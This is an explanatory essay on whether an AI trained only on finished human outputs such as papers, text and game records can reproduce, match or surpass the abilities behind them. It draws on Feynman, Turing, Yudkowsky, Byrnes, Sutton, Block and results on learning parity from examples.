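# Can intelligence be learned from its outputs alone, without the development that produced them?

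## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from what people have written down. That record consists of finished works such as articles, proofs, program code, transcripts and the moves of chess games. It contains far less about how people developed the ability to produce them. The question of whether a system can acquire that ability from the finished works alone applies to learning in general and is older than language models.

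Richard Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Suppose a model reads every paper he published, but nothing about his schooling, his discarded drafts or the accidents that changed the direction of his work. The papers contain rules for calculating, diagrams that shorten the calculations, and results, but very little about how he arrived at them. In his Nobel lecture, *The Development of the Space-Time View of Quantum Electrodynamics*, Feynman (1965) said that scientists write their articles to "cover all the tracks", and he described how he had developed his own work.

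Feynman took an indirect route to his path-integral formulation of quantum mechanics. As an undergraduate he read the standard books on quantum electrodynamics and could not follow the careful proofs, but he did understand the remarks that the theory made no sense. He decided that an electron cannot act on itself and fell in love with the idea. In graduate school he learned what was wrong with it but kept it anyway. He and his supervisor, John Wheeler, built a version in which influences run backward as well as forward in time, but he could not turn it into a quantum theory. At a beer party in Princeton he happened to meet a visiting physicist, Herbert Jehle, who mentioned a paper by Paul Dirac that might help. The next day, as they looked at the paper together, Feynman tried the step that led to his formulation. He said that most of the ideas he had developed along the way did not appear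 in the final result.

### Three claims

The claim that a model could "learn physics" from those papers can mean any of three things. The weakest is reproduction, where the model does the kind of work already on record, such as solving another scattering problem by Feynman's rules. A stronger claim is that the model could do new work of the same rank, as important to the physics of its own day as Feynman's methods were to the physics of the 1940s. The strongest is that it could surpass the physicists who wrote the papers.

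Evidence for reproduction need not support either of the others. Feynman once did in an evening, and in more general form, a calculation that had taken a colleague named Slotnick six months. Physics students now learn Feynman's rules from textbooks and do similar calculations as homework, but that doesn't show that they could have invented the rules.

A model can surpass the people it learned from without producing new work of the same rank as theirs. A pocket calculator surpasses every mathematician at long division, though it can't prove theorems. Similarly, a model that made fewer mistakes than any living physicist would surpass them all at routine calculation, even if it produced no new theory. Some game-playing models do beat the people whose games they learned from, which raises the question of what else, if anything, they are better at.

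Equal results also don't show that two systems work the same way. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call two systems "weakly equivalent" when they produce the same outputs, however they work internally. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people with AI agents on a battery of cognitive tasks. Measures of how they did a task reliably distinguished the two, even where they performed about equally well. This is good evidence that people and AI agents can perform similarly in different ways, but it is no evidence that the human way is better or that high-quality new work requires it.

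### How a model learns from a record

Training usually begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to raise the probability of the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T, training tries to lower the log loss:

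L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. For the two-word text "electrons repel", with each word counted as one token, a model might give "electrons" a probability of 1/100 as the opening word and "repel" a probability of 1/4 after "electrons". With natural logarithms, the loss is (4.61 + 1.39)/2, or 3.00. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 20, which means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. If further training raises the probability of "repel" to 1/2, the loss falls to 2.65 and the perplexity to about 14.

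The formula includes only the recorded words, so it has no term for the writer or for anything the writer tried and threw away. A model with only this training is called a base model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), puts great weight on this step, holding in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The predictors are improving. OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its base models on a fixed, held-out sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A falling loss is direct evidence that a model predicts the record better, which bears on whether it can reproduce that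 record. Showing that it can produce new work of the same rank takes a further argument.

Imitation learning is the broader idea of training a system to act as recorded demonstrators did. For example, a system can be trained on a master's board games to play the move the master played in each position. Next-token prediction on human text closely resembles this, because the text so far serves as the situation and the next token as the act.

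Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrators. The system makes its own attempts, a scoring rule, called the reward, grades them, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. A computer can check whether a proof is valid or who won a game, so the training signal (the information that changes the model) may include things no human has written down. But this signal is sparse, because in the simplest case a whole attempt gets one grade, while next-token prediction provides a correction at every token.

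Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A model can also be its own teacher, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, where the teacher is the same model given a demonstration. Training on the human record is somewhat like distillation with humanity as the teacher. The comparison is useful but limited, because engineers can put a million new questions to a teacher model, whereas no one can question people who have died, such as Feynman.

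### What the record leaves out

The papers leave out the *working*, meaning the steps, mistakes and abandoned attempts that led to an output. The biologist Peter Medawar thought that scientific writing hides it by design. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because of the standard order of papers rather than their facts. Results come first and discussion afterwards, as if the scientist had gathered observations with an empty mind and only then wondered what they meant. On Medawar's account, real inquiry starts from a guess, and the guess decides which observations matter. If that is right, a learner who took papers as a guide to scientific thinking would pick up a false picture of it, which may be worse than an incomplete one.

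Some working survives. Scientists leave notebooks, programmers keep histories of their changes, and people argue in public. Feynman's published lecture also records his working, though he reconstructed it from memory some eighteen years later. Richardson and colleagues are therefore right to say that people "rarely" record such things, rather than never. One can test how much of this working a model needs by training with it and without it.

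*Developmental history* is everything that formed the producer before the output, including inheritance, upbringing, schooling, training and experience. A complete archive of Feynman's drafts would still lack most of it. The drafts would show him trying one formula after another, but not why, as a student who could not follow the proofs in Dirac's book, he took its closing complaint about the state of the theory as a personal challenge. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity makes the same point about literature, arguing that a truly creative model would need the limited, odd set of texts that one person has read over a lifetime, along with the life experience that person brought to them.

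*Chance variation* means the random differences in development or search that make one individual unlike another. For example, Jehle might have sat at another table. Such variation can produce an *idiosyncrasy*, a stable trait that others do not share. By the end of these years, Feynman had a habit of thinking about whole paths through space and time, and what he called "a disrespect for the Hamiltonian method", the usual practice of following a system from one instant to the next.

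Feynman thought such oddities mattered to physics because two theories can make all the same predictions and still lead physicists to try different changes when they want to go beyond them. If every student learns the fashionable version, the field comes up with fewer hypotheses. Two physicists whose outputs have been identical so far could therefore produce different work later. This is one man's reflection on his own successful career, and he allowed that most people who take up a peculiar viewpoint will get nothing from it.

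From here on, an *error* is a mistake in the record, such as a wrong sign in a published equation. Chance variation can also make one person's output differ from another's, but it arises in the producer, and its results may be correct. Feynman and his colleague Hans Bethe once got an infinite answer at a blackboard where a correct calculation would have given a finite one, and they never discovered what they had done wrong. Their slip was part of the working, and would have become an error in this sense only if they had published it.

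The distinction matters when a model is trained on many people's writing. If a hundred physicists each make a mistake in a different place, a model that leans towards what most of them wrote will drop the mistakes, but it will also drop a viewpoint that only one of them holds.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write the program by hand "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Looking for a faster method, he identified three things that make an adult mind what it is: its initial state (say, at birth), its education, and its experience other than education. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

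Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that something like it would be fairly easy to program. He did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

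Turing proposed to do part of the teaching with rewards and punishments, in a way recognisable as reinforcement learning. A reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes them less likely. But this method gives the pupil roughly no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would receive a great many blows. So the machine would need language too. Turing also advised building in a random element, which makes chance variation part of how the machine learns. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. Many different behaviours would probably do, and a random search avoids getting stuck in a long stretch where there are none.

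A language model fits Turing's division awkwardly. The network's design and starting weights make up the initial state, and the training text has to count as the education. But Turing thought education required communication in both directions between teacher and pupil, and he used the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as his example. Training text can't reply to the model. Reinforcement learning restores some of this exchange by grading the model's outputs.

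In the same paper, Turing describes a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried. Turing was arguing that failing to find the laws behind someone's behaviour does not prove that there are none, but the example also shows that even a very simple program can be hard to work out from its outputs. It is an extreme case, since physicists' papers contain explanations and build on one another, and language models do predict text they have never seen.

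People disagree about the question mostly because they disagree about what ability consists of. Richardson and colleagues place it in the activity of attempting, failing and revising. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, places it in a capacity to go on learning, which an imitator with frozen weights lacks. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people can take more ability than being one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels of description, because at the level where the description fits a language model, it also fits a human.

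## Arguments about whether predicting people requires their abilities

Language models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, learn from text that people wrote. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, argues that a model may need to be more intelligent than the people who wrote the text in order to predict it. One reader of the piece reported hearing the opposing view from skilled engineers at Google, that a model that predicted the text perfectly would be about as capable as its writers and no more. Yudkowsky thinks that view is wrong.

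### When predicting is harder than writing

His simplest example is a list of number triples, each giving the product of two primes followed by the primes. One line might be "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put the product first. A model that reads from left to right is given 8633 and has to predict 89. To do that reliably, it must factor 8633, for instance by trying the primes in turn until it reaches the twenty-fourth, 89, which divides it. If the line had been "89, 97, 8633", the model couldn't have reliably predicted the primes, but it could have predicted the product by multiplying them.

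Suppose a writer picks two different two-digit primes at random and lists the smaller before the larger, with their product either after them or before them. There are 21 such primes and so 210 possible pairs, which means that even a perfect predictor has a total log loss of ln 210, or about 5.35, on each line. All of that loss falls on whichever comes first, the primes or the product, because the rest of the line follows from it. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same in both orders, but the work needed to reach it differs. An ordinary computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets it factor the result in any practical time. When the product comes first, a predictor that can't factor has the unavoidable loss on the product and further loss on the first prime.

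The line is hard to predict because the writer didn't work things out in the order the text presents them. This is true of a lot of finished work. A mathematician may arrive at an odd-looking definition by working backwards from the proof that needs it, then print the definition on page one. A model predicting the definition from the text above it lacks the steps that led the mathematician there, and researchers have proved theorems about how much harder learning can become when such steps are missing.

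Yudkowsky's other cases are closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists may have been unable to predict. A model has to predict each word of a rap on the fly, even if the rap took someone an hour to write. People also make mistakes, and an actress who could predict exactly which ones a person would make could play that person convincingly without being prone to them herself.

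*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives an example from astronomy. In the late 1500s Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night, but he never found the law behind the positions. Johannes Kepler later found it using Brahe's data. In the example, a model trained only on texts written up to 1601 would have to predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The better it predicted the position of Mars, the lower its loss would be, so training would favour whatever in the network captured the motion of the planets, even though Brahe could not have explained that motion. I find this the most persuasive of the examples because the positions the model has to predict depend on how Mars moves, not on how well Brahe understood it.

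The same page describes this as only an argument "in principle", and notes that language models trained on orbital trajectories have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A network can predict a path well using patterns that hold only for orbits like those in its training data.

### What training actually reaches

These examples all describe what a perfect predictor would need, and training doesn't produce perfect predictors. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT won't factor large numbers. But he also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, and this is the claim his critics dispute.

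One detailed reply points out that people face an unlimited prediction task too. A common view in neuroscience is that the brain works partly by predicting what the senses will deliver next, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. A physicist looking for the Higgs boson, for example, has to predict the combined results of huge numbers of particle collisions. Humans attempt this task without having godlike abilities, so on this argument the difficulty of doing a task perfectly does not measure the ability of whoever attempts it.

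The reply is that a network has limited capacity, and training uses it where it lowers the loss most. Suppose one token in ten million is a prime that the model could predict only by factoring, and that factoring would lower the loss on that token by 5. The average loss would fall by 0.0000005. If slightly better guesses about common words lowered the average loss by 0.001, the improvement would be 2,000 times as large. The same reasoning applies to human mistakes. A network can often predict a systematic mistake with the least capacity by running something like the process that leads to it, but random slips are almost impossible to predict.

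A commenter on the debate argued that training a program on a task doesn't necessarily give it the abilities that perfect performance would require. The commenter's example was a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A program trained on it will win a third of the time, like anyone who plays at random.

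Yudkowsky has since endorsed a narrower reading, in which the training objective continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level. This is correct and is enough to refute the engineers' argument, but it doesn't establish how far any particular network will improve.

The same commenter asked whether a model becomes capable *in order to* predict what people write, as the Brahe example suggests, or *by* predicting it. In the second case, the model might learn to reproduce the useful steps of human reasoning, which lead to correct conclusions when a model takes them too. One could compare a model's direct forecast of how a news story ends with the forecast it reaches by writing out what a careful person would think. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability depends on the reasoning people have recorded, and it may be weakest on new work for which they have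 recorded none.

### Understanding what produced the text

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could ever surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce their text, he argued, so a good enough predictor has to infer them. One could then ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the model could extrapolate from real people.

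Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, and Sutskever said from the data of regular people. His answer is plausible when the imaginary person combines traits that real people have separately, such as one physicist's command of experiment and another's of mathematics. It is much less certain for a person more insightful than anyone who has ever written. Next-token prediction corrects a model's guesses against text by real writers, and the imaginary person has written none, so the model may produce what people expect a genius to sound like.

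Sutskever's claim also depended on the network being smart enough, and he has since become more doubtful about the networks. In a second interview (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025), he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two statements are compatible because perfect prediction might require understanding, while the prediction that training achieves requires much less of it.

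Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues against people who say that a language model can't think because it merely predicts tokens. He distinguishes the process that shaped a system from what the system does. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about reproduction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain also adjusts its connections during a person's lifetime to predict the next sensory input. A child learns addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but afterwards the child can add without thinking about that prediction.

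He illustrates this with research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network must track how many characters the line already contains. It places the counts along a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating the helix. A separate feature for every count would require too many features, and a single feature that rises with the count would be too imprecise. Nobody designed this method, and it is very different from a table of which token tends to follow which.

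Alexander's argument shows that an ability can't be dismissed as "merely" prediction, but not that prediction builds every ability a person has. He also allows that the differences between the two kinds of system may matter.

### Imitating someone who keeps learning

Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, thinks one of those differences, continual learning, matters a great deal. He uses the term for the way a person changes over 20 years in a new career, acquiring concepts that build on earlier concepts. Much discussion of continual learning treats it more narrowly, as a problem of losing track of information, which a longer memory would fix. Longer memory would not replace the learning Byrnes describes, because no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do without those 20 years.

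Byrnes's argument in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* starts from a deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. It begins with random weights, and a fixed rule updates them as it plays. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each move one of these programs makes as it improves at the game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays on. It may well copy the moves in its training data, but Byrnes denies that it will keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays in ways that never appeared in that data.

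The reason is that training a transformer searches only among transformers, whereas an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through every possible program, find the Q-network's learning rule and run it. With its weights frozen, the transformer would have to reproduce, in the temporary activity of its network, what millions of weight updates do to the Q-network. Byrnes says that in practice the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have learned after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which is no longer imitation learning.

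So he expects a language model to be good at imitating a man called Joe, both as he is today and after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect it to imitate the process by which Joe changes, at least not well enough to spend years building a field that no one has written about. The record shows many people at different stages of learning, but not what happened inside them to take them from one stage to the next.

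#### The linear algebra experiment

In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which someone trains a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further? Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not.

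Byrnes bases his explanation on how a transformer reads. To produce each token, it passes the text through a fixed number of layers in sequence, called a forward pass. Understanding eigenvectors requires some grasp of matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what matrices are, and a beginner's textbook is full of sentences that connect one unfamiliar concept to another. Byrnes argues that there are too few layers to build up all these concepts in one pass. The model's weights don't change between tokens, so it has to start building again with each one. A student with the same books would take weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so by the fifth week she would understand a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first.

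Byrnes adds that it wouldn't help to supply the notes that Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann made while inventing parts of the subject in the 1800s. If he is right, putting the working behind a discovery in a model's context window is no substitute for learning from it. Training on the working is different because it changes the weights.

No one had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. He thinks his view fits what people see in practice. For example, models do worse in large private codebases full of unfamiliar connections, and mathematicians had not seen them produce useful new conceptual frames. The second observation is weaker evidence now that AI systems have produced new mathematics later in 2026, though a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

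#### Notes, long contexts and depth

The obvious reply is that a model can write things down. After an hour on a bug, it can leave itself a note about where to look next time. Models vary in how well they use such notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignores it, and predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes answers that notes only give the model more text to consult. He argues that a man from 30,000 BC with a database of everything in a thousand modern textbooks still couldn't design a laser scanner, because he wouldn't understand the entries.

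A more technical reply is that a long context can substitute for changing the weights. A transformer stores the activity that each token produces at each layer, and can use it when processing later tokens. So a model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and store a representation of the concept that later passes can use at an early layer. Byrnes objects that anything computed in a late layer can get back to an early one only through the token the model writes, which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

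Byrnes's opponent accepts the restriction but argues that a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million steps in sequence, because each token feeds into the next pass. Reinforcement learning might also teach the model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly. Byrnes thinks no text, however well written, could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. His opponent grants that current models are bad at this and claims only that better ones might manage it. Neither has a proof, and they disagree mainly about how much a model can understand from a well-chosen page of text.

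Another commenter thought the limit Byrnes described came from the transformer architecture rather than from imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out only about D successive steps of learning in one pass, however its weights were trained. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward from step to step, has no such limit. One reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning successfully to step 100. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a large enough state could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but doubts that anyone could train one to do it at a useful scale. He also accepts that his argument applies to other ways of training a model whose weights then stay fixed, so the limit his title attributes to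 imitation belongs at least as much to transformers with fixed weights.

Some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of other programs and reported that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes is unconvinced. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game, and then beats it in five minutes, has learned the game but has not necessarily learned how to learn. As a fairly simple test, he suggests cutting off the training data well before the original program has finished improving. If the transformer keeps improving beyond the best performance in its training data, it has picked up some of the learning process itself.

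#### Letting the weights change

Engineers can also update the weights by training a model on its own notes, or by training it to answer without a document the way it would if it had the document, which resembles the self-distillation described earlier. Byrnes counts this as real continual learning because the weights change, but he doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to invent useful new concepts and absorb them.

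The long-standing obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, large pretrained models suffer from this much less than the small networks in older research, but they still lack the cumulative side of learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Models can often pick up a new task from examples in their context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge beyond that context. The essay adds that a model may not need to learn a field as efficiently as a mathematician does to find something new in it.

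How much this limits new work therefore depends on how often that work needs new concepts. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that AI research may need few of them, because the ideas it draws on are already well developed and can still lead to many useful results. Inventing something like Feynman's path integrals might need more.

### Goals and contact with the world

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, makes a more basic objection in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He says a language model learns what a person did in a situation and, implicitly, that it should do the same. In his view, it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also argues that because it has no goal, there is no right thing for it to say and nothing to check its answers against. In reinforcement learning, the reward defines what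 is right and gives the system something to check against.

Patel objected that next-token prediction consists of guessing, being surprised and adjusting. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, whereas he means a test against what the world does in response.

He is right about the difference between watching and acting, but he overstates it when he says that there is no ground truth. Brahe's journal contains ground truth about Mars, though it can't show what would have happened if Brahe had pointed his instruments somewhere else. A model trained on records of experiments learns what followed from the experiments people chose, and for anything else it has to rely on whatever general pattern it has found.

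In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of AI agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Silver and Sutton also write that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that can be gained from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

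In Sequoia Capital's 2026 conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton gave the further reason that no body of training data can prepare a system for the particular part of the world it ends up in. He argued that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Javed, his former student and co-founder, applied this to scientific revolutions. He said that someone like Einstein takes in what is known, forms new abstractions from experience and then plans with them, and that current systems lack this ability entirely. The AI researcher Tom Zahavy makes a related argument about the leap from experience to new axioms.

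The best reply to Sutton is that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. Patel made this argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He pointed to models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after training on problems with checkable answers, and argued that no model could have reached that standard by reinforcement learning from scratch. To see why, suppose a proof takes 50 correct steps in a row and the only reward comes at the end. A system that gets each step right one time in a thousand will succeed once in 10¹⁵⁰ attempts, so in practice it will never receive a reward to learn from. A system that has learned from human proofs to get each step right nine times in ten will succeed about once in 194 attempts.

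Sutton treated mathematics as a special case even in the first interview, because its rules are known and a system can be given the goal of finding a proof. He also granted that one could, in principle, start with human knowledge and add experience later. He worries about this approach because, he says, AI researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computation. By 2026 he was saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and Javed was happy with any amount of pretraining as long as learning continued afterwards. Their disagreement with Patel is therefore much smaller than the first interview suggested. All three agree that imitation alone is not enough, but they still differ on whether it is a good starting point.

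### Block's machine

All these arguments link what a system does to what goes on inside it. The philosopher Ned Block showed in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) why this needs care by imagining a machine built to pass Turing's typed conversation test for a fixed time, say an hour. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. It would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

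No one could build Block's machine. For a 1,000-word conversation with only ten sensible choices for each word, its list would need 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because his claim was about what intelligence means. If two systems can behave identically and only one is intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

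The size of the list also shows why language models can't work that way in general. A model with a trillion weights has far too little room to store every conversation it could have, so it has to generate most of its replies from something more compact, like the helix that Claude uses to count characters. It can still memorise particular passages, which is why a good answer to a well-known exam question is weak evidence of ability.

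Block's machine has another weakness that is relevant to new work. Its list covers only an hour of conversation, so it can't reply after that, whereas a person who had given the same replies up to then could keep talking.

### What argument can settle

Reasoning alone can rule out some sweeping claims. Learning to predict text written by humans doesn't limit a model to human ability, as the primes and Brahe's journal show. Nor can anyone infer from a model's training objective that it doesn't think, or from behaviour that matches people's that it thinks as they do. A transformer of fixed depth can also do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass, however it was trained.

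Whether a model can do new work of the same rank depends on facts about particular systems. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if training can find the abilities that lower the loss with the resources the network has. Byrnes's holds only if notes and stored activity are poor substitutes for changed weights over the length of a real discovery, and if discoveries depend on concepts that the record lacks. Sutton's practical advice depends on whether starting from human data eventually holds a system back. Researchers could test such claims by training the model on data that excludes linear algebra, or by stopping the Q-network's lessons halfway.

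## What mathematics says about learning from answers alone

A learner that sees only finished answers can fail to identify the process that produced them for two reasons. Several processes may fit the answers, so the learner can't tell which one produced them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. It's also possible that only one process fits, but finding it would take impractically long.

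### Many processes, one record

Any finite record of outputs could have come from more than one process. Someone who writes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 may be doubling each time, which gives 32 next. But these numbers are also the most pieces you can get by marking 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on the edge of a disc and cutting straight between every pair, and with six points the most is 31. A sixth number would rule out at least one of these rules but leave countless others. Every learner therefore has to favour some processes over others before it sees any data, and most favour simple ones.

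Often the ambiguity does no harm. One person adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 50 by 101. Both get 5,050, and their methods would also agree if the list ended at any other number, so a model that learned either method could give the same answers as both people. The ambiguity matters when the possible methods give different answers in a case that will come up, or when the learner needs to know more about a person than what they will do next.

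Goals are an example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and slips. Together they give the policy π, a full list of what the person does in every situation:

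p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Take a man who always chooses cake over fruit. He may value cake at 1 and fruit at 0, and pick the higher. He may value cake at −1 and fruit at 0, and reliably pick the worse option. Or he may not care, and take cake out of habit. He would choose cake every time in all three cases, so watching him for another ten years wouldn't show which is true. A friend who wants to order him something he will enjoy needs to know.

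Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account of a person's behavior doesn't help identify his goals. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing all of the person's goals, and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goals it receives, predicts the same behavior and adds only a few symbols to the program. A realistic account of his goals and biases is also likely to be longer than one in which he wants nothing and simply does what he does. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

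A system can still imitate a person, and the proof even assumes an observer who already predicts him perfectly. But a system meant to surpass him has to identify which of his choices were mistakes. The rules of chess or a proof checker can expose some mistakes, but no such test shows which theory is worth ten years of a physicist's work. To judge that, a learner needs assumptions about what people want that their behaviour can't supply.

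### Twenty hidden positions

Computation can be an obstacle even when only one process fits the record. Suppose a woman secretly picks 20 out of 100 positions. Given a string of 100 bits (zeros and ones), she answers 1 if her 20 positions hold an odd number of ones and 0 if they hold an even number. Her answer is called the parity of those bits. A learner sees random strings with her answers and has to predict her answers to new strings.

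There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 positions from 100. Identifying one takes about 69 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number, and each answer supplies at most one bit. A wrong set agrees with her on half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 79 examples, the chance that any wrong set remains is less than one in a thousand. Her answers are then almost certainly enough to identify her set, but a computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about 17,000 years to go through them all.

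Algebra offers a much faster way. Let aᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden set and 0 if it isn't, and let xᵢ be the bit in position i of an example. Each example then gives an equation. The sum of aᵢxᵢ over all positions, counting 1 + 1 as 0, equals her answer. Suppose there are three positions, and she answers 1 for 110, 1 for 011 and 0 for 010. The last example shows a₂ = 0, so the first gives a₁ = 1 and the second gives a₃ = 1. The hidden set is therefore positions 1 and 3. With 100 positions, about 110 examples are almost always enough to determine every aᵢ, and a computer solves the equations in a fraction of a second.

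Neural networks normally learn by gradient training rather than by solving equations. Gradient training lowers the loss in many small steps, so it relies on partly right solutions scoring better than wrong ones. With parity, a model that has found 19 of the 20 positions scores no better than one that has found none. Both predict the answer correctly only half the time, because a single missing bit can change whether the total is odd or even.

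Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) tried this with a transformer in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. The hidden set contained half of the positions in each string. On 32-bit strings, the network had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. There are only about 600 million possible sets of 16 positions, few enough for a computer to check in seconds.

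Errors in the answers make learning harder. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong at random. The learner has only one answer to each question, so it can't remove most of the errors by taking a majority vote of several independent answers. About 300 examples still contain enough information to identify the right set, since it matches nine answers in ten and a wrong set matches about five. But the algebra fails because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate, so that a sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6% of the time.

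At 100 positions, brute force can overcome this. A random batch of 100 examples is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries, so a computer can keep solving batches until a solution fits the rest of the data. At 1,000 positions, a batch of 1,000 is free of errors less than once in 10⁴⁵ tries. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that no method solves large cases quickly. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) traces the use of this belief in cryptography and learning theory back to the early 1990s. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives a new algorithm for a related task, but it runs only as fast as methods from 2003 and 2005.

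### Showing the steps

Now suppose the woman also writes down the running parity, which records after each hidden position whether the number of ones so far is odd. If the hidden bits begin 1, 0, 1, 1, she writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the entry before it and one bit of the string, so the learner can look for the one position out of 100 that accounts for each change. This leaves 2,000 candidates to check over the 20 steps instead of 5.4 × 10²⁰, and 20 examples are almost always enough to find the right position at every step.

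The running parity also makes errors much less harmful. If one entry in ten is wrong, the right position still accounts for the change between two entries 82% of the time, against about 50% for a wrong position. You can tell them apart by counting over a few hundred examples.

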